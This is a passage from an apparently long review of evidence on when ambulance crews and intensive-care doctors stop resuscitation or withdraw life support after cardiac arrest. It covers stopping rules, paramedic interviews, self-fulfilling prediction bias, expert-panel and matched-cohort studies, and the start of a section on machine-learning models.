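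Crews elsewhere have overridden stopping criteria even more often. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that in the three and a half years after one ambulance service introduced a stopping protocol, crews took 131 of 235 eligible adults (56%) to hospital although they met the criteria for stopping. All 131 died. The share taken to hospital was 63% when an injury caused the arrest and 54% otherwise.

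Where crews need a doctor's permission to stop, the doctor can also override the rule. In one group of regional services, 91 patients met the criteria for stopping. Paramedics asked to stop for 81 of them, and doctors agreed for 65. Obstacles for paramedics included distraught families. Doctors refused because the hospital was near, the patient had not received adrenaline, or the connection to the crew was poor.

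### Detroit before and after adoption

Detroit adopted the basic rule on June 1, 2018. Husain, Chalek and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Termination of Resuscitation Rules in Detroit*, compared 656 arrests before that date with 650 after it. Similar numbers of patients met the rule's criteria in the two periods. Crews took 77% of them to hospital before adoption and, according to the paper, 34% afterward. Survival among all patients was 5.8% before adoption and 5.5% afterward. Husain and colleagues conclude that the rule reduced transport without affecting survival.

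The conclusion looks weaker when one separates the patients who met the rule from those who didn't:

| Patients who survived | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Rule recommends stopping | 13 of 444 (2.9%) | 4 of 453 (0.9%) |
| Rule recommends continuing | 25 of 212 (11.8%) | 32 of 197 (16.2%) |
| All patients | 38 of 656 (5.8%) | 36 of 650 (5.5%) |

After adoption, there were nine fewer survivors among patients for whom the rule recommended stopping. There were seven more among the rest, so the total fell by only two. The drop of nine may be due to chance or a change in the patients, but some patients may have died who would have lived if crews had kept going. The rule's specificity also appeared to rise, from 65.8% to 88.9%, but this could happen without any real improvement, because fewer patients have the chance to survive despite the rule's prediction when crews follow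 it.

The study is also too small to rule out a serious fall in survival. With about 650 patients in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of nearly three percentage points, which would be about half of Detroit's survivors, to a rise of just over two.

The paper's table of how each attempt ended lists only 211 deaths at the scene after adoption. Crews must therefore have taken at least 242 of the 453 patients to hospital, or 53%, not 34%. Detroit's registry generally counts ROSC only if the pulse lasted 20 minutes or was present when the crew's care ended, while the original rule counts any ROSC. Some of the 13 early survivors may therefore have had a brief pulse that would have meant continuing under the original rule.

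Some patients in Detroit survived because crews overrode the rule. The four survivors after the rule's adoption must all have been transported despite it, since patients declared dead at the scene do not survive, barring autoresuscitation. They make up 1.7% to 2.6% of the patients transported despite the rule, depending on which transport figure is right. None of the four had good brain function on leaving hospital, whereas four of the 13 survivors before adoption did.

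After seeing the data, Husain and colleagues also tried adding a fourth criterion, under which the rule would recommend stopping only if the ambulance had taken longer than about seven and a half minutes to arrive. This version would not have recommended stopping for any of the 36 patients who later survived, but by the statistical rule of three it could still do so for about 8% of survivors.

### Crews who stop more often than a rule would

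In Ontario and Detroit, the rule recommended stopping more often than crews were used to, but in the Dutch region of Nijmegen it recommended stopping less often than crews did. Verhaert, Bonnes and colleagues (2016), in *Termination of resuscitation in the prehospital setting*, reviewed 598 arrests that advanced crews there had treated between 2008 and 2011 without any stopping rule. Crews stopped at the scene for 46% of patients. The advanced rule would have recommended stopping for only 6%, and following it would have raised the share going to hospital from 54% to 94%.

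The rule recommended continuing so often because someone had witnessed 73% of the arrests and a bystander had given CPR in 54%. Either one rules out a recommendation to stop, however long the patient has gone without a pulse. The crews gave most weight to whether the heart had restarted. The odds that they stopped were 35.6 times as high for patients who had not regained a pulse as for those who had. The rhythm, the location, the response time and whether anyone saw the collapse mattered much less.

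If the crews had followed the rule, they would have continued resuscitation for about 240 more patients. At a survival rate of 1%, the customary threshold for futility, two or three of those patients would have lived, and crews would have made some 240 journeys with CPR under way. Nobody knows the real percentage, because the crews had stopped. Overall, 15% of the patients in Nijmegen survived, about twice the English figure. That makes it hard to argue that the crews were recklessly quick to stop, although the favorable circumstances of the arrests probably explain much of the difference.

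Verhaert and colleagues advise services to work out locally what a rule would do before adopting it. The advanced rule leads to less stopping and more transport in a service that already stops often, but it reduces transport in one that takes everyone to hospital. The effect of a decision aid therefore depends on the decisions it replaces as well as on its accuracy.

### How much practice varies

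Services differ widely in how often their crews already stop resuscitation at the scene. Crews stopped for 16% of patients in Detroit before the rule, 46% in Nijmegen and 58% in England. Libby and Pasichow (2025) note in *When Is It Acceptable to Terminate Resuscitation in Prehospital Settings?* that protocols for stopping and for transport vary across the United States.

The time crews spend before stopping also varies. Detroit's protocol calls for 30 minutes of CPR without ROSC before a crew consults a doctor about stopping. During the pandemic in 2020, the city considered stopping after only ten minutes, and Husain and colleagues cite research showing no significant change in the share of patients who regained a pulse. This is limited reassurance, because most patients who regain a pulse do so early and few need longer. The spread of 14 to 30 minutes among unsuccessful attempts in US hospitals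 reflects differences between patients as well as between teams.

British ambulance services apply the same national guideline differently. As part of the PROTECTeD project, Smyth, Brown and colleagues surveyed every ambulance service in England and those of Scotland and Wales. All of them let registered professionals such as paramedics stop resuscitation when the heart shows no electrical activity (asystole), and a few also let less qualified ambulance technicians stop. All but one let registered professionals stop when the heart has electrical activity but no pulse, usually after senior advice, though one service leaves the decision entirely to the professional.

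Some services also allow termination when the heart is still in a rhythm that a shock can treat, if advanced treatment has failed. They mostly reserve this decision for doctors and critical care paramedics. The universal rule never recommends stopping once a crew has given a shock, so some British clinicians can stop in cases where the rule would not recommend it.

### How accurate clinicians' predictions are

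Researchers can test clinicians' judgment by comparing their predictions with outcomes, and for CPR the predictions are poor. When 51 physicians made 713 estimates of patients' chances of surviving CPR in hospital, the average estimate was no higher for those who lived than for those who died.

Many clinicians also do not know the general odds of survival. In the Swiss survey *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, 57.6% of professionals estimated survival after arrests outside hospital to within five percentage points. Only 25.2% did so for arrests in hospital, and 47.5% guessed too high. The public was much further off, estimating average survival outside hospital at 62.9%, compared with the professionals' 12.7%.

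Estimates for particular patients vary even among specialists. *Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning* describes a small, unpublished exercise in which 17 doctors from intensive care and cardiac units estimated survival from four descriptions of arrests. Their estimates differed from the actual and modelled figures by up to a factor of three. The model's developers cite the exercise as a reason to use tools like theirs.

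Studies differ on whether clinicians are too optimistic or too pessimistic about patients in intensive care. In one study of 51 patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest, 59 clinicians made 414 daily predictions of survival over the first five days. They were correct 62% of the time, and in 96% of their errors they predicted that a patient would live who then died. Their median confidence was 80 out of 100. Some of those deaths may have followed withdrawal of life support, so some of the optimistic predictions may have been right about whether the patient could have survived.

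Clinicians were too pessimistic about patients on ventilators, most of whom may not have had a cardiac arrest. *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* found that doctors and nurses ranked patients by chance of survival fairly well (area under the curve 0.74 to 0.78), and that senior doctors did no better than junior ones. But when they estimated the chance of survival at between 0% and 60%, the share of patients alive after 28 days was about 20 percentage points higher than their estimate. About one in five patients whom they gave almost no chance survived.

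For a stopping decision, misjudging how high patients' risk is does more harm than ranking them in the wrong order. A doctor or model that ranks patients correctly but overestimates each one's risk by 20 percentage points will propose stopping treatment for people who have a real chance.

Asking several people may improve predictions of whether a patient will die. *The simple observational critical care studies* compared predictions that students, nurses and physicians made within three hours of a patient's admission to intensive care. All three groups were moderately accurate, with no significant difference between them. When more of them expected a patient to die, the risk of death was higher and the predictions were more accurate.

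### Why paramedics continue when they expect death

Poor forecasts are only one reason clinicians and rules disagree. For *Negotiating grey areas* (Gardiner, Eli and colleagues, 2024), the PROTECTeD researchers interviewed 31 paramedics from two English ambulance services about 32 recent resuscitation attempts. All the paramedics described guidelines as the main driver of their decisions. They handled 25 of the cases within the standard guidelines and asked a senior colleague for support in six of the other seven.

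Many paramedics nevertheless said they had continued resuscitation when they believed it was pointless. Smyth, Brown and colleagues report that the paramedics were often confident that a patient would die or have a very poor quality of life, but felt obliged to go on. The guideline constrained them, and they were unsure whether they were allowed to stop. Some felt the same obligation when a patient was young, even after more than 30 minutes of advanced treatment with no electrical activity in the heart and no CPR from a bystander.

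Paramedics had the most doubt about patients with electrical activity in the heart but no pulse. One paramedic was taking such a patient to hospital when another crew suggested stopping resuscitation, since the heart rhythm looked incompatible with life and the hospital would surely stop anyway. The paramedic carried on because they "felt a little bit uneasy calling it on the scene." Paramedics who were unsure always chose the cautious course, either taking the patient to hospital with CPR under way or calling a senior colleague.

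An AI aid that defers on these patients would often return the decision to someone just as unsure. Deferring is more useful if the decision goes to someone with more experience and the authority to stop, and some services already have such people on call. But a call can also prolong treatment. A senior paramedic who was reluctant to resuscitate a 101-year-old woman phoned for advice and was told the crew should start, at least for 20 minutes. The woman died, and the paramedic thought her death was undignified.

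The paramedics were also influenced by pressures that no published rule includes. After deciding to stop, some kept going a little longer so that relatives could come into the room. One had been slower to stop ever since seeing a patient recover spontaneously after a long resuscitation had ended. Another, 17 hours into a shift, began to doubt decisions that would normally have been routine. Decisions about transport also depended partly on whether the stairs were narrow and whether the crew had a machine to give compressions on the way down.

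Most of the paramedics said that age affected their assessment, although the guideline did not mention it. They hurried more for younger patients, treated them for longer and more often took them to hospital. Some of this reflects a real difference in prognosis, but one paramedic suggested that crews identify with patients close to their own age. Ontario crews also gave the patient's age as their reason for overriding the rule, and none of those patients survived.

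Clinical guidelines protected the paramedics as well as directing them. Griffiths, Slowther and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical issues in termination of resuscitation decision-making*, analyzed the same paramedics' accounts and found that they relied on guidelines instead of their personal values, which sometimes caused them moral distress. For them, preventing harm meant saving lives, but also sparing patients an undignified death or a life with severe brain damage. In the project's final report, *Exploring and improving resuscitation decisions in out of hospital cardiac arrest*, Smyth, Brown and colleagues warn that the existing guideline may increase the risk of moral injury, the lasting harm of having to act against one's conscience.

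The project also interviewed 24 emergency department clinicians, who had no complaints about crews bringing in patients with CPR under way. Most thought paramedics should have the power to stop where appropriate, but some wanted senior hospital doctors to decide. Paramedics felt obliged to continue partly to avoid criticism, but by these accounts the hospital staff were not making that criticism.

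Interviews show how paramedics explain their decisions, which may differ from what drove them. Purkarthofer, Edgar and colleagues (2026), in *Journal club*, consider the study sound but doubt that its findings apply to other countries or ambulance systems. They add that group interviews might have shown more about how crews decide together. The wider literature does suggest that non-medical influences are common. Milling et al. (2022), in *Non medical factors in prehospital resuscitation decision making*, reviewed 27 studies and identified five main themes, with the patient's characteristics and ethical questions prominent among them.

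### The missing comparison

Nobody has shown whether patients do better when crews follow a stopping rule or when they decide for themselves. Smyth, Gunson and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2024 and found no randomized trial of any stopping rule. The Ontario study compared a rule with taking everyone to hospital. The Nijmegen researchers applied the rule on paper, years later, so they could not know which patients might have lived if crews had not stopped. The Detroit study compared two periods, but crews and doctors mixed rule and judgment in both.

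Some intensive care studies have compared doctors directly with severity scores, but the scores were general ones and the predictions concerned prognosis after admission. Their results conflict. In one study, cited by the developers of the machine learning model, doctors predicted survival better than the scores 24 hours after admission, although both were only moderately accurate.

A randomized trial would need about 22,000 patients to detect a fall in survival from 8% to 7% with the usual 80% power. That is more than seven months of resuscitation attempts in England. Randomizing whole ambulance stations would be more practical but would require even more patients. A smaller study could ask crews to record their own decision before seeing the rule's recommendation, and to continue treatment whenever the two disagreed. This would reveal some of the errors made by the crews and by the rule,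 but crews would have to keep treating patients they believed they could not save.

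## Cohort and expert-panel studies: what stopping hides

When doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma, nobody finds out whether that patient could have recovered. The same is true when a crew stops CPR. But researchers have more evidence from intensive care, because the records include test results from before the withdrawal. In some places doctors almost never withdraw life support, so similar patients there live or die while still being treated. Several teams have used this information to estimate how many patients could have recovered.

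### How a bad sign comes to look worse

Suppose 1,000 patients in a coma have a bad sign, such as pupils that do not react to light, and 100 of them would recover if doctors kept treating them, a true recovery rate of 10%. Doctors withdraw life support from 80% of these patients, without being able to tell which ones would recover. Of the 200 who stay on treatment, 20 recover. The recorded recovery rate for patients with the sign is then 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

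Doctors who learn that only 2% of patients with the sign recover have a good reason to withdraw treatment more often, which lowers the recovery rate again. The table shows how the results change as withdrawal becomes more common. It also includes another 1,000 patients, without the sign, so that specificity and the area under the curve (AUC) can be calculated. Doctors keep treating all of these patients, and 500 recover.

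| Share of patients with the sign from whom doctors withdraw | Recoveries seen | Apparent recovery rate | Missed survivors | Apparent specificity | Apparent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% | 0 | 83% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 20 | 2% | 80 | 96% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.5% | 95 | 99% | 0.83 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% | 99 | 99.8% | 0.83 |

The patients and the sign are the same in every row. Of the 600 patients who could recover, 100 have the sign, so a rule that recommended stopping whenever it appeared would be wrong for one in six of them. If doctors withdraw treatment from 95% of patients with the sign, however, researchers would calculate a specificity of 99%, which is what developers of stopping rules aim for. The calculated specificity is higher because most of the patients who would have counted as errors died after treatment was withdrawn.

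Leaving out the withdrawn patients and looking only at the 200 whom doctors kept treating is reliable only if the doctors chose without regard to who would recover. They did in this example, so the recovery rate is 20 of 200, or 10%. Real doctors tend to keep treating patients who look more promising. If the 200 included 40 of the 100 recoverable patients, the recovery rate would be 20% among the treated and 4% among everyone with the sign, and neither is close to 10%. Without any assumption about the 800 withdrawn patients in the original example, we can conclude only that between 2% and 82% of patients with the sign could have recovered.

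In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) call a prediction transformative if it causes a death that would not otherwise have happened, and operative if it only determines how an unavoidable poor outcome comes about. In the example, 80 of the withdrawals are transformative and 720 are operative. Ethical debate has mostly concerned cases like the 80, but none of the 800 can be used to judge the sign, because nobody can tell which patients belong to which group.

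Doctors also get one-sided feedback. If a doctor is too hopeful and continues treatment, the patient's poor outcome reveals the mistake, but if the doctor is too pessimistic and withdraws it, the patient dies as predicted. A doctor could therefore be too pessimistic for a whole career and never see a prediction fail. Continuing treatment would test a pessimistic prediction directly, but if the prediction is right, the patient may survive in the condition that withdrawal was meant to prevent. Mertens and colleagues see a conflict here between the interests of the current patient and those of future patients.

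### Why accuracy checks miss the harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prediction model can harm patients and still pass the check a hospital would normally run after adopting it, which is whether its accuracy has held up.

Their proof concerns a simplified hospital. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, doctors either treat them or don't, and they either survive or die. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone. Afterward, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above a threshold. If the treatment helps both groups of patients, introducing the model cannot lower the AUC. Patients with the better outlook are still treated and do as well as before, while those with the worse outlook go untreated and do worse. This widens the gap between the groups,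 which raises the AUC. In the table above, it rises from 0.74 to 0.81 while 80 people who could have recovered die.

These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past patients, so testing it on old records from another hospital would have given no warning. The effect does not require unusual treatments either. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

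Conversely, if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and give them extra treatment that works, those patients do better than predicted and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then stop using it even though it was saving lives.

Calibration seems to offer a better check. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% chance of recovery do recover. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed any decision that mattered. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose treatment changed. In the worked example, a model that correctly gave patients with the sign a 10% chance would look badly calibrated once doctors began to withdraw treatment, because only 2% would recover. The mismatch would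 at least reveal a problem, but the usual remedy is to update the model on recent data, which would replace the correct 10% with 2%.

A model built on records from a hospital where doctors already withdrew from 80% of these patients would predict 2% from the start. If practice did not change, the model would stay calibrated indefinitely, even though it had never correctly predicted what treatment could achieve. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models come from data in which some patients had already received the treatment that the model is supposed to inform, and AI models trained on hospital records have the same problem.

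Computer scientists call predictions that change what they predict "performative," and Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on them. One of their examples is a mortality model that leads doctors to withdraw treatment. Another is a model of hospital readmission, which can prove itself wrong if staff respond to a high predicted risk by giving the patient more support. Researchers measure such a model by its performative risk:

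PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on its predictions, and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong prediction. A model can lower its performative risk by predicting better or by prompting decisions that make its predictions come true. If it predicts death for everyone with the bad sign, it is wrong about 10% of them when doctors treat everyone and about 2% when doctors withdraw treatment from 80%. So a low performative risk is not evidence that advice to stop is safe.

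Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem does not fit intensive care exactly, because it assumes that doctors treated everyone (or no one) before the model arrived. In fact, they were already withdrawing treatment from some patients. The mechanism still applies, as the worked example shows, but how much harm it does depends on how many of those patients could have recovered.

### Early withdrawal and late awakening

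The risk is greatest if doctors withdraw life-sustaining therapy before patients have had time to wake. *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Clive, Singh and colleagues, 2026) identified 938 patients in Boston hospitals who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. After withdrawal, 444 (47%) died, 189 of them within three days of admission. Guidelines now advise against judging a patient's neurological outlook that early. Some of the records date back to 2001, though, and the study did not separate withdrawals because of brain injury from withdrawals for other reasons.

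Decisions come even earlier for patients whom doctors put on a heart-lung machine during CPR. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* covers 510 such decisions and reports a median time to the decision of two days, with more decisions on the first day than on any other. In 59% of cases the reason was a poor neurological outlook. Doctors also limit treatment early when the prognosis is unclear, as they did for about a third of such patients in a German cohort described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*.

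Most patients who wake do so within a few days, but many take longer. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, among patients who wake, 64% to 88% of those who were not cooled do so within 72 hours of ROSC, and 51% to 90% of those who were cooled to protect the brain do so within 72 hours of rewarming. In a Paris registry, Paul, Bougouin and colleagues (2016), in *ESICM LIVES 2016*, found that 56 of the 194 patients who woke (29%) did so more than 48 hours after sedation ended. Lybeck, Cronberg and colleagues (2017), in *37th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, analyzed a large temperature-control trial in which the last recorded awakening was on day 22.

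Sedation is one reason patients wake late. Cooling and the kidney or liver damage that often follows a cardiac arrest both slow the clearance of sedatives, so a patient can seem more severely injured than they are. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (Kim, Oh and Lim, 2026) covers 213 patients in Seoul who could not obey commands 72 hours after ROSC. Twenty (9.4%) later woke, at a median of 4.4 days. Of the 19 whom the team could follow for six months, 14 had recovered well enough to live independently. The true share of late awakeners may be higher, because the team counted patients as never waking if they died or if doctors withdrew their life support.

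Kim and colleagues looked for features that could have identified the 20 in advance. Seventeen still had a corneal reflex (they blinked when something touched the eye), compared with about a fifth of those who never woke. The 20 also had less neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. A corneal reflex together with an NSE level below 90 nanograms per milliliter identified 14 of the 20. The combination is a good reason to keep treating someone, but a bad test for deciding who gets more time, because it would have missed the other six.

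*Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* describes another group of cooled patients, in which late awakeners made up about 13% of the total and a third of those who recovered well. During the first 48 hours, bedside examination could not distinguish them from patients with irreversible brain injury. Hospitals could observe a late awakening only if treatment lasted long enough, so all these figures probably understate how many patients would wake late.

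### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists to estimate the outcomes that withdrawing life support had hidden. They used the records of 2,391 patients treated at one Pittsburgh center between 2010 and 2022 who were unresponsive after resuscitation. Of these patients, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 had an observed poor outcome, either brain death or discharge without regaining responsiveness. The other 1,431 (60%) had indeterminate outcomes. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological outlook. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the team included them because doctors might have held back some treatment.

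The share of patients who could have recovered ranges from 26%, if all 1,431 would have died anyway, to 86%, if all of them would have recovered. To narrow this range, 38 international experts spent 1,032 hours reviewing the cases by video, in groups of three or four. A presenter showed them the records, scans and brain-wave recordings and answered their questions. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, on a seven-point scale from no chance to more than 50%.

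| Threshold for the chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts split | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

Elmer and colleagues emphasize that in 63.8% of cases at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. That figure depends on how many experts reviewed each case. If three experts each independently had a 25% chance of giving such an estimate, at least one would do so in 58% of cases. The median estimate was below 1%. Lagebrant and colleagues cite the panel as having agreed in a third of cases that the chance was above 1%, but that third is the share in which the experts agreed it was below 1%.

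The estimates still imply some lost lives. With each answer taken at the bottom of its range, about 6 of the 1,431 patients would have recovered if the most pessimistic expert was always right, and about 37 if the most optimistic was. Both figures are minimums because many of the ranges included higher chances of recovery.

There are good reasons to think the experts were too pessimistic. They knew the patients had died, and they had gained their experience in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support, so they never saw many of their own past errors. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders, although the outsiders may have been less sure about a hospital they did not know. Estimates were also lower for patients who had died within 72 hours than for those who died later.

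Nobody can check the estimates for the 1,431 patients themselves, but the team tested the experts by mixing in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling them. The median estimate for these patients was above 50%, and no expert put any of them below 25%. That is reassuring, but their records ran until they left hospital, so they probably contained more evidence of recovery than the records of someone who died on day three. By the rule of three, 30 cases without a serious error are also compatible with experts badly underestimating as many as one recovering patient in ten.

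The answers depended heavily on which expert gave them. In 19% of cases the experts differed by at least three points on the seven-point scale. One expert was more pessimistic than the median in 9 of 12 cases, and another was more optimistic in 20 of 26. Experts usually gave the same answer when shown the same case again a year or more later. An AI aid that learned from one of these specialists would pick up that person's optimism or pessimism along with their knowledge. An aid that handed back every case where specialists disagreed about the 1% threshold would hand back nearly half of these cases.

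The timing of withdrawal in Pittsburgh is also a concern. Patients who recovered woke after a median of 47 hours, but a quarter took more than 91 hours. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook had taken place by 76 hours.

### Following patients who stay on life support

Another approach is to study only patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, enrolled patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. They excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew life support within four weeks and nine they could not trace a year later. Of the remaining 101, 33 had a good outcome at 12 months, meaning at most moderate disability. The other 68 were severely disabled or dead.

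The team tested four signs that guidelines recommend for predicting a poor outcome. A false alarm is a patient who had the sign but recovered well. The table gives false alarms as a share of all patients who had the test and recovered well.

| Sign | False alarms by day 7 | False alarms by day 14 | Share of poor outcomes it identified by day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 | 25% |
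| Brain waves (EEG) almost flat, or flat with bursts of activity | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 | 44% |
| No response in the brain's cortex to an electrical pulse at the wrist | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| NSE of at least 90 micrograms per liter of blood | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 | 10% |

A single sign in the first week was a poor basis for withdrawing life support. Relying on missing reflexes would have meant withdrawing it from about one in six of the patients who went on to recover. Repeating the tests and using each patient's last result before day 14, instead of the first, cut the false alarm rate from 18% to 3% for reflexes and from 10% to 0% for EEG.

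Combining signs helped too. By day 7, 15 patients had at least two bad signs, and one of them recovered. That patient had no reflexes and a very abnormal EEG, but both signs had gone by the second week. By day 14, 16 patients had two or more bad signs and none recovered. With only 16 patients, though, a true recovery rate of up to about 17% would still be compatible with seeing no recoveries.

Excluding the 39 patients whose treatment doctors withdrew may also have affected the result. Staff and families knew the test results, and these patients had much worse signs than the rest. Almost half lacked the cortical response, compared with 7% of the other patients who did badly and none who recovered. If one of the 39 would have recovered despite two bad signs, the table would not include that false alarm.

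Goetze and colleagues argue that such cases are unlikely. They fitted a statistical model to the patients who had stayed on treatment and applied it to 30 of the 39. For 27 of these, it predicted a poor outcome with at least 90% probability. But the model was based on only 74 patients, and the team could not check its predictions for the 30, because those patients had died or had their treatment limited. The exclusion also covers only the first four weeks. The team did not systematically record why patients died after that, so some later deaths may have followed a decision to limit treatment.

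Goetze and colleagues tested whether behavior could help predict the outcome for patients with one bad sign or none. They used the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, which scores a patient from 0 to 23 on responses such as following an object with the eyes or obeying a command. The first score did not predict the outcome, but the best score within 14 days did, with a median of 17 among patients who recovered well and 4 among the others. Of the 19 patients who had at most one bad sign in the first week and a best score of 3 or lower, 17 had a poor outcome and two recovered well, so this cut-off is much too unreliable for a recommendation to stop. A high score did not guarantee recovery either, as six of the 19 patients who scored at least 21 had a poor outcome.

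### Places where doctors rarely withdraw

In South Korea and parts of Italy, doctors seldom or never withdraw life support, so researchers can see what happens to patients with very bad signs who stay on treatment. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the outcomes of such patients to estimate what would have happened to 497 patients from two international trials, TTM and TTM2, if their treatment had continued. Doctors had withdrawn life support from all 497 more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, at a median of 143 hours, at least partly because of their neurological outlook.

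The team estimated each patient's likelihood of having life support withdrawn from facts such as age, first heart rhythm, and time to return of spontaneous circulation. They then paired patients whose life support was withdrawn with Korean or Italian patients who had a similar likelihood and the same number of bad signs. A good outcome meant independence in basic daily activities after six months.

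| Patients compared | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more bad signs, 133 pairs with Korea | 0 | 0 |
| Two or more bad signs, 69 pairs with Italy | 0 | 0 |
| Any number of bad signs, 298 pairs with Korea | 1 (0.3%) | 55 (18%) |
| Any number of bad signs, 166 pairs with Italy | 0 | 43 (26%) |

The result for patients with two or more bad signs is the best available evidence that doctors can sometimes withdraw life support without losing anyone who would have recovered well. Including Korean and Italian patients outside the matched pairs, 413 patients had at least two bad signs, and none had a good outcome. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%, which is still below the customary 1% threshold for futility. But even where doctors do not withdraw life support, they may treat a patient less intensively if they expect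 a poor outcome, so the prediction could still be partly self-fulfilling.

In the matched pairs, 15% of the Korean patients and 25% of the Italian patients with two or more bad signs were alive after six months, all with severe disability. So a patient who is correctly predicted to lose independence can still survive when predicted to die.

The results for the other patients are much more worrying. The 18% and 26% recovery rates cover all the matched patients, although the paper's summary presents them as rates for patients with an unclear prognosis, meaning at most one bad sign. About half of the matched patients had two or more bad signs, and none of those patients recovered. All 55 Korean recoveries were therefore among the 148 patients with fewer than two recorded bad signs, a rate of 37%. The same calculation for the Italian patients gives 43 of 94, or 46%.

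After adjusting for differences between the groups, Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 17% to 18% of the 497 patients, about 85 people, would have had a good outcome if doctors had not withdrawn life support. Almost all of these estimated good outcomes were among the 194 patients without two recorded bad signs. Doctors had withdrawn life support after the 72 hours that guidelines require. Earlier studies with matched controls also found fewer good outcomes when doctors withdrew it sooner.

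The estimate of 85 is probably too high. The team did not match patients on how deeply unconscious they were when doctors withdrew treatment, so some of the Korean and Italian patients may already have been showing signs of waking. The team also included withdrawals made only partly for neurological reasons, so other serious illnesses may have influenced the decision for some trial patients. The trials enrolled mostly people whose arrest had a cardiac cause, while the registries included all causes.

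### Where the results agree and clash

The studies agree most closely about patients with several bad signs. None of the 413 such Korean and Italian patients recovered well, nor did any of the 16 German patients who still had at least two signs in the second week. The only exception was a German patient whose two early signs disappeared. The evidence would fairly strongly support an aid that recommended withdrawal only when at least two signs agreed, and still agreed on a second test, but such an aid would rarely recommend it. In the German cohort, the signs identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who had poor outcomes. In the two trials, 39% of the patients from whom doctors withdrew treatment did not have two recorded bad signs.

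Estimates for the remaining patients differ widely. In the German cohort, 29 of the 71 patients with at most one bad sign in the first week had a good outcome (41%), similar to the Korean and Italian figures. In Seoul, only about 9% of patients still in a coma at 72 hours ever woke. The Seoul patients were more severely injured, judging by their NSE levels, and the German figure excludes patients from whom doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment. If all 39 of those patients had died or been severely disabled anyway, the share of good outcomes in the whole German group would drop from 33% to 24%.

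The expert panel's estimates are harder to reconcile with the matched cohorts. Even the most optimistic expert's estimate for each Pittsburgh patient, taken at the top of its range, implies that about 7% of the 1,431 patients would have recovered, compared with 17% to 18% of the trial patients. This calculation assumes a 25% chance for the 203 patients whom at least one expert put above 10%. The panel's figure is lower even though its definition of recovery was looser and included patients who were awake but dependent on others.

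The estimates differ partly because the studies included different patients. The Pittsburgh group included people who died of organ failure within hours, whereas everyone in the matched study had survived for more than three days. The experts' estimates may also be too low because they knew that the patients had died, while the matched study's may be too high because its patients may have been less deeply unconscious. The true share of withdrawn patients who could have recovered probably lies between the two estimates. Even the panel's lower figures include 70 patients whom every expert gave at least a 5% chance of recovery, and an aid should not recommend stopping for such patients.

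*Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes a new study that should reduce some of this uncertainty. It tests early predictions within a large trial, STEPCARE. Under the trial's protocol, doctors should not withdraw life support on neurological grounds alone during the first 72 hours, so researchers will see who wakes in that time. After that, doctors may withdraw it, and researchers will not know which of those patients would have woken later.

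## Tests of AI models on past patients

A trained model can use many more facts than a paramedic can keep in mind, but it learns from the same kind of incomplete records used to develop the stopping rules. Tests on past patients show how much accuracy the extra facts add and how much a model's advice depends on its developers' assumptions about patients whose outcomes are unknown.

### A stopping rule from machine learning

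In 2024, researchers published a stopping rule built with off-the-shelf AI software and Japan's national registry. They used records of 302,799 adults whose arrests probably had a cardiac cause. They trained the software on cases from 2016 and 2017 to predict survival for one month with good brain function, then tested it on 153,374 cases from 2018 and 2019. The full model used 11 facts about each patient and had an AUC of 0.965 in this test.

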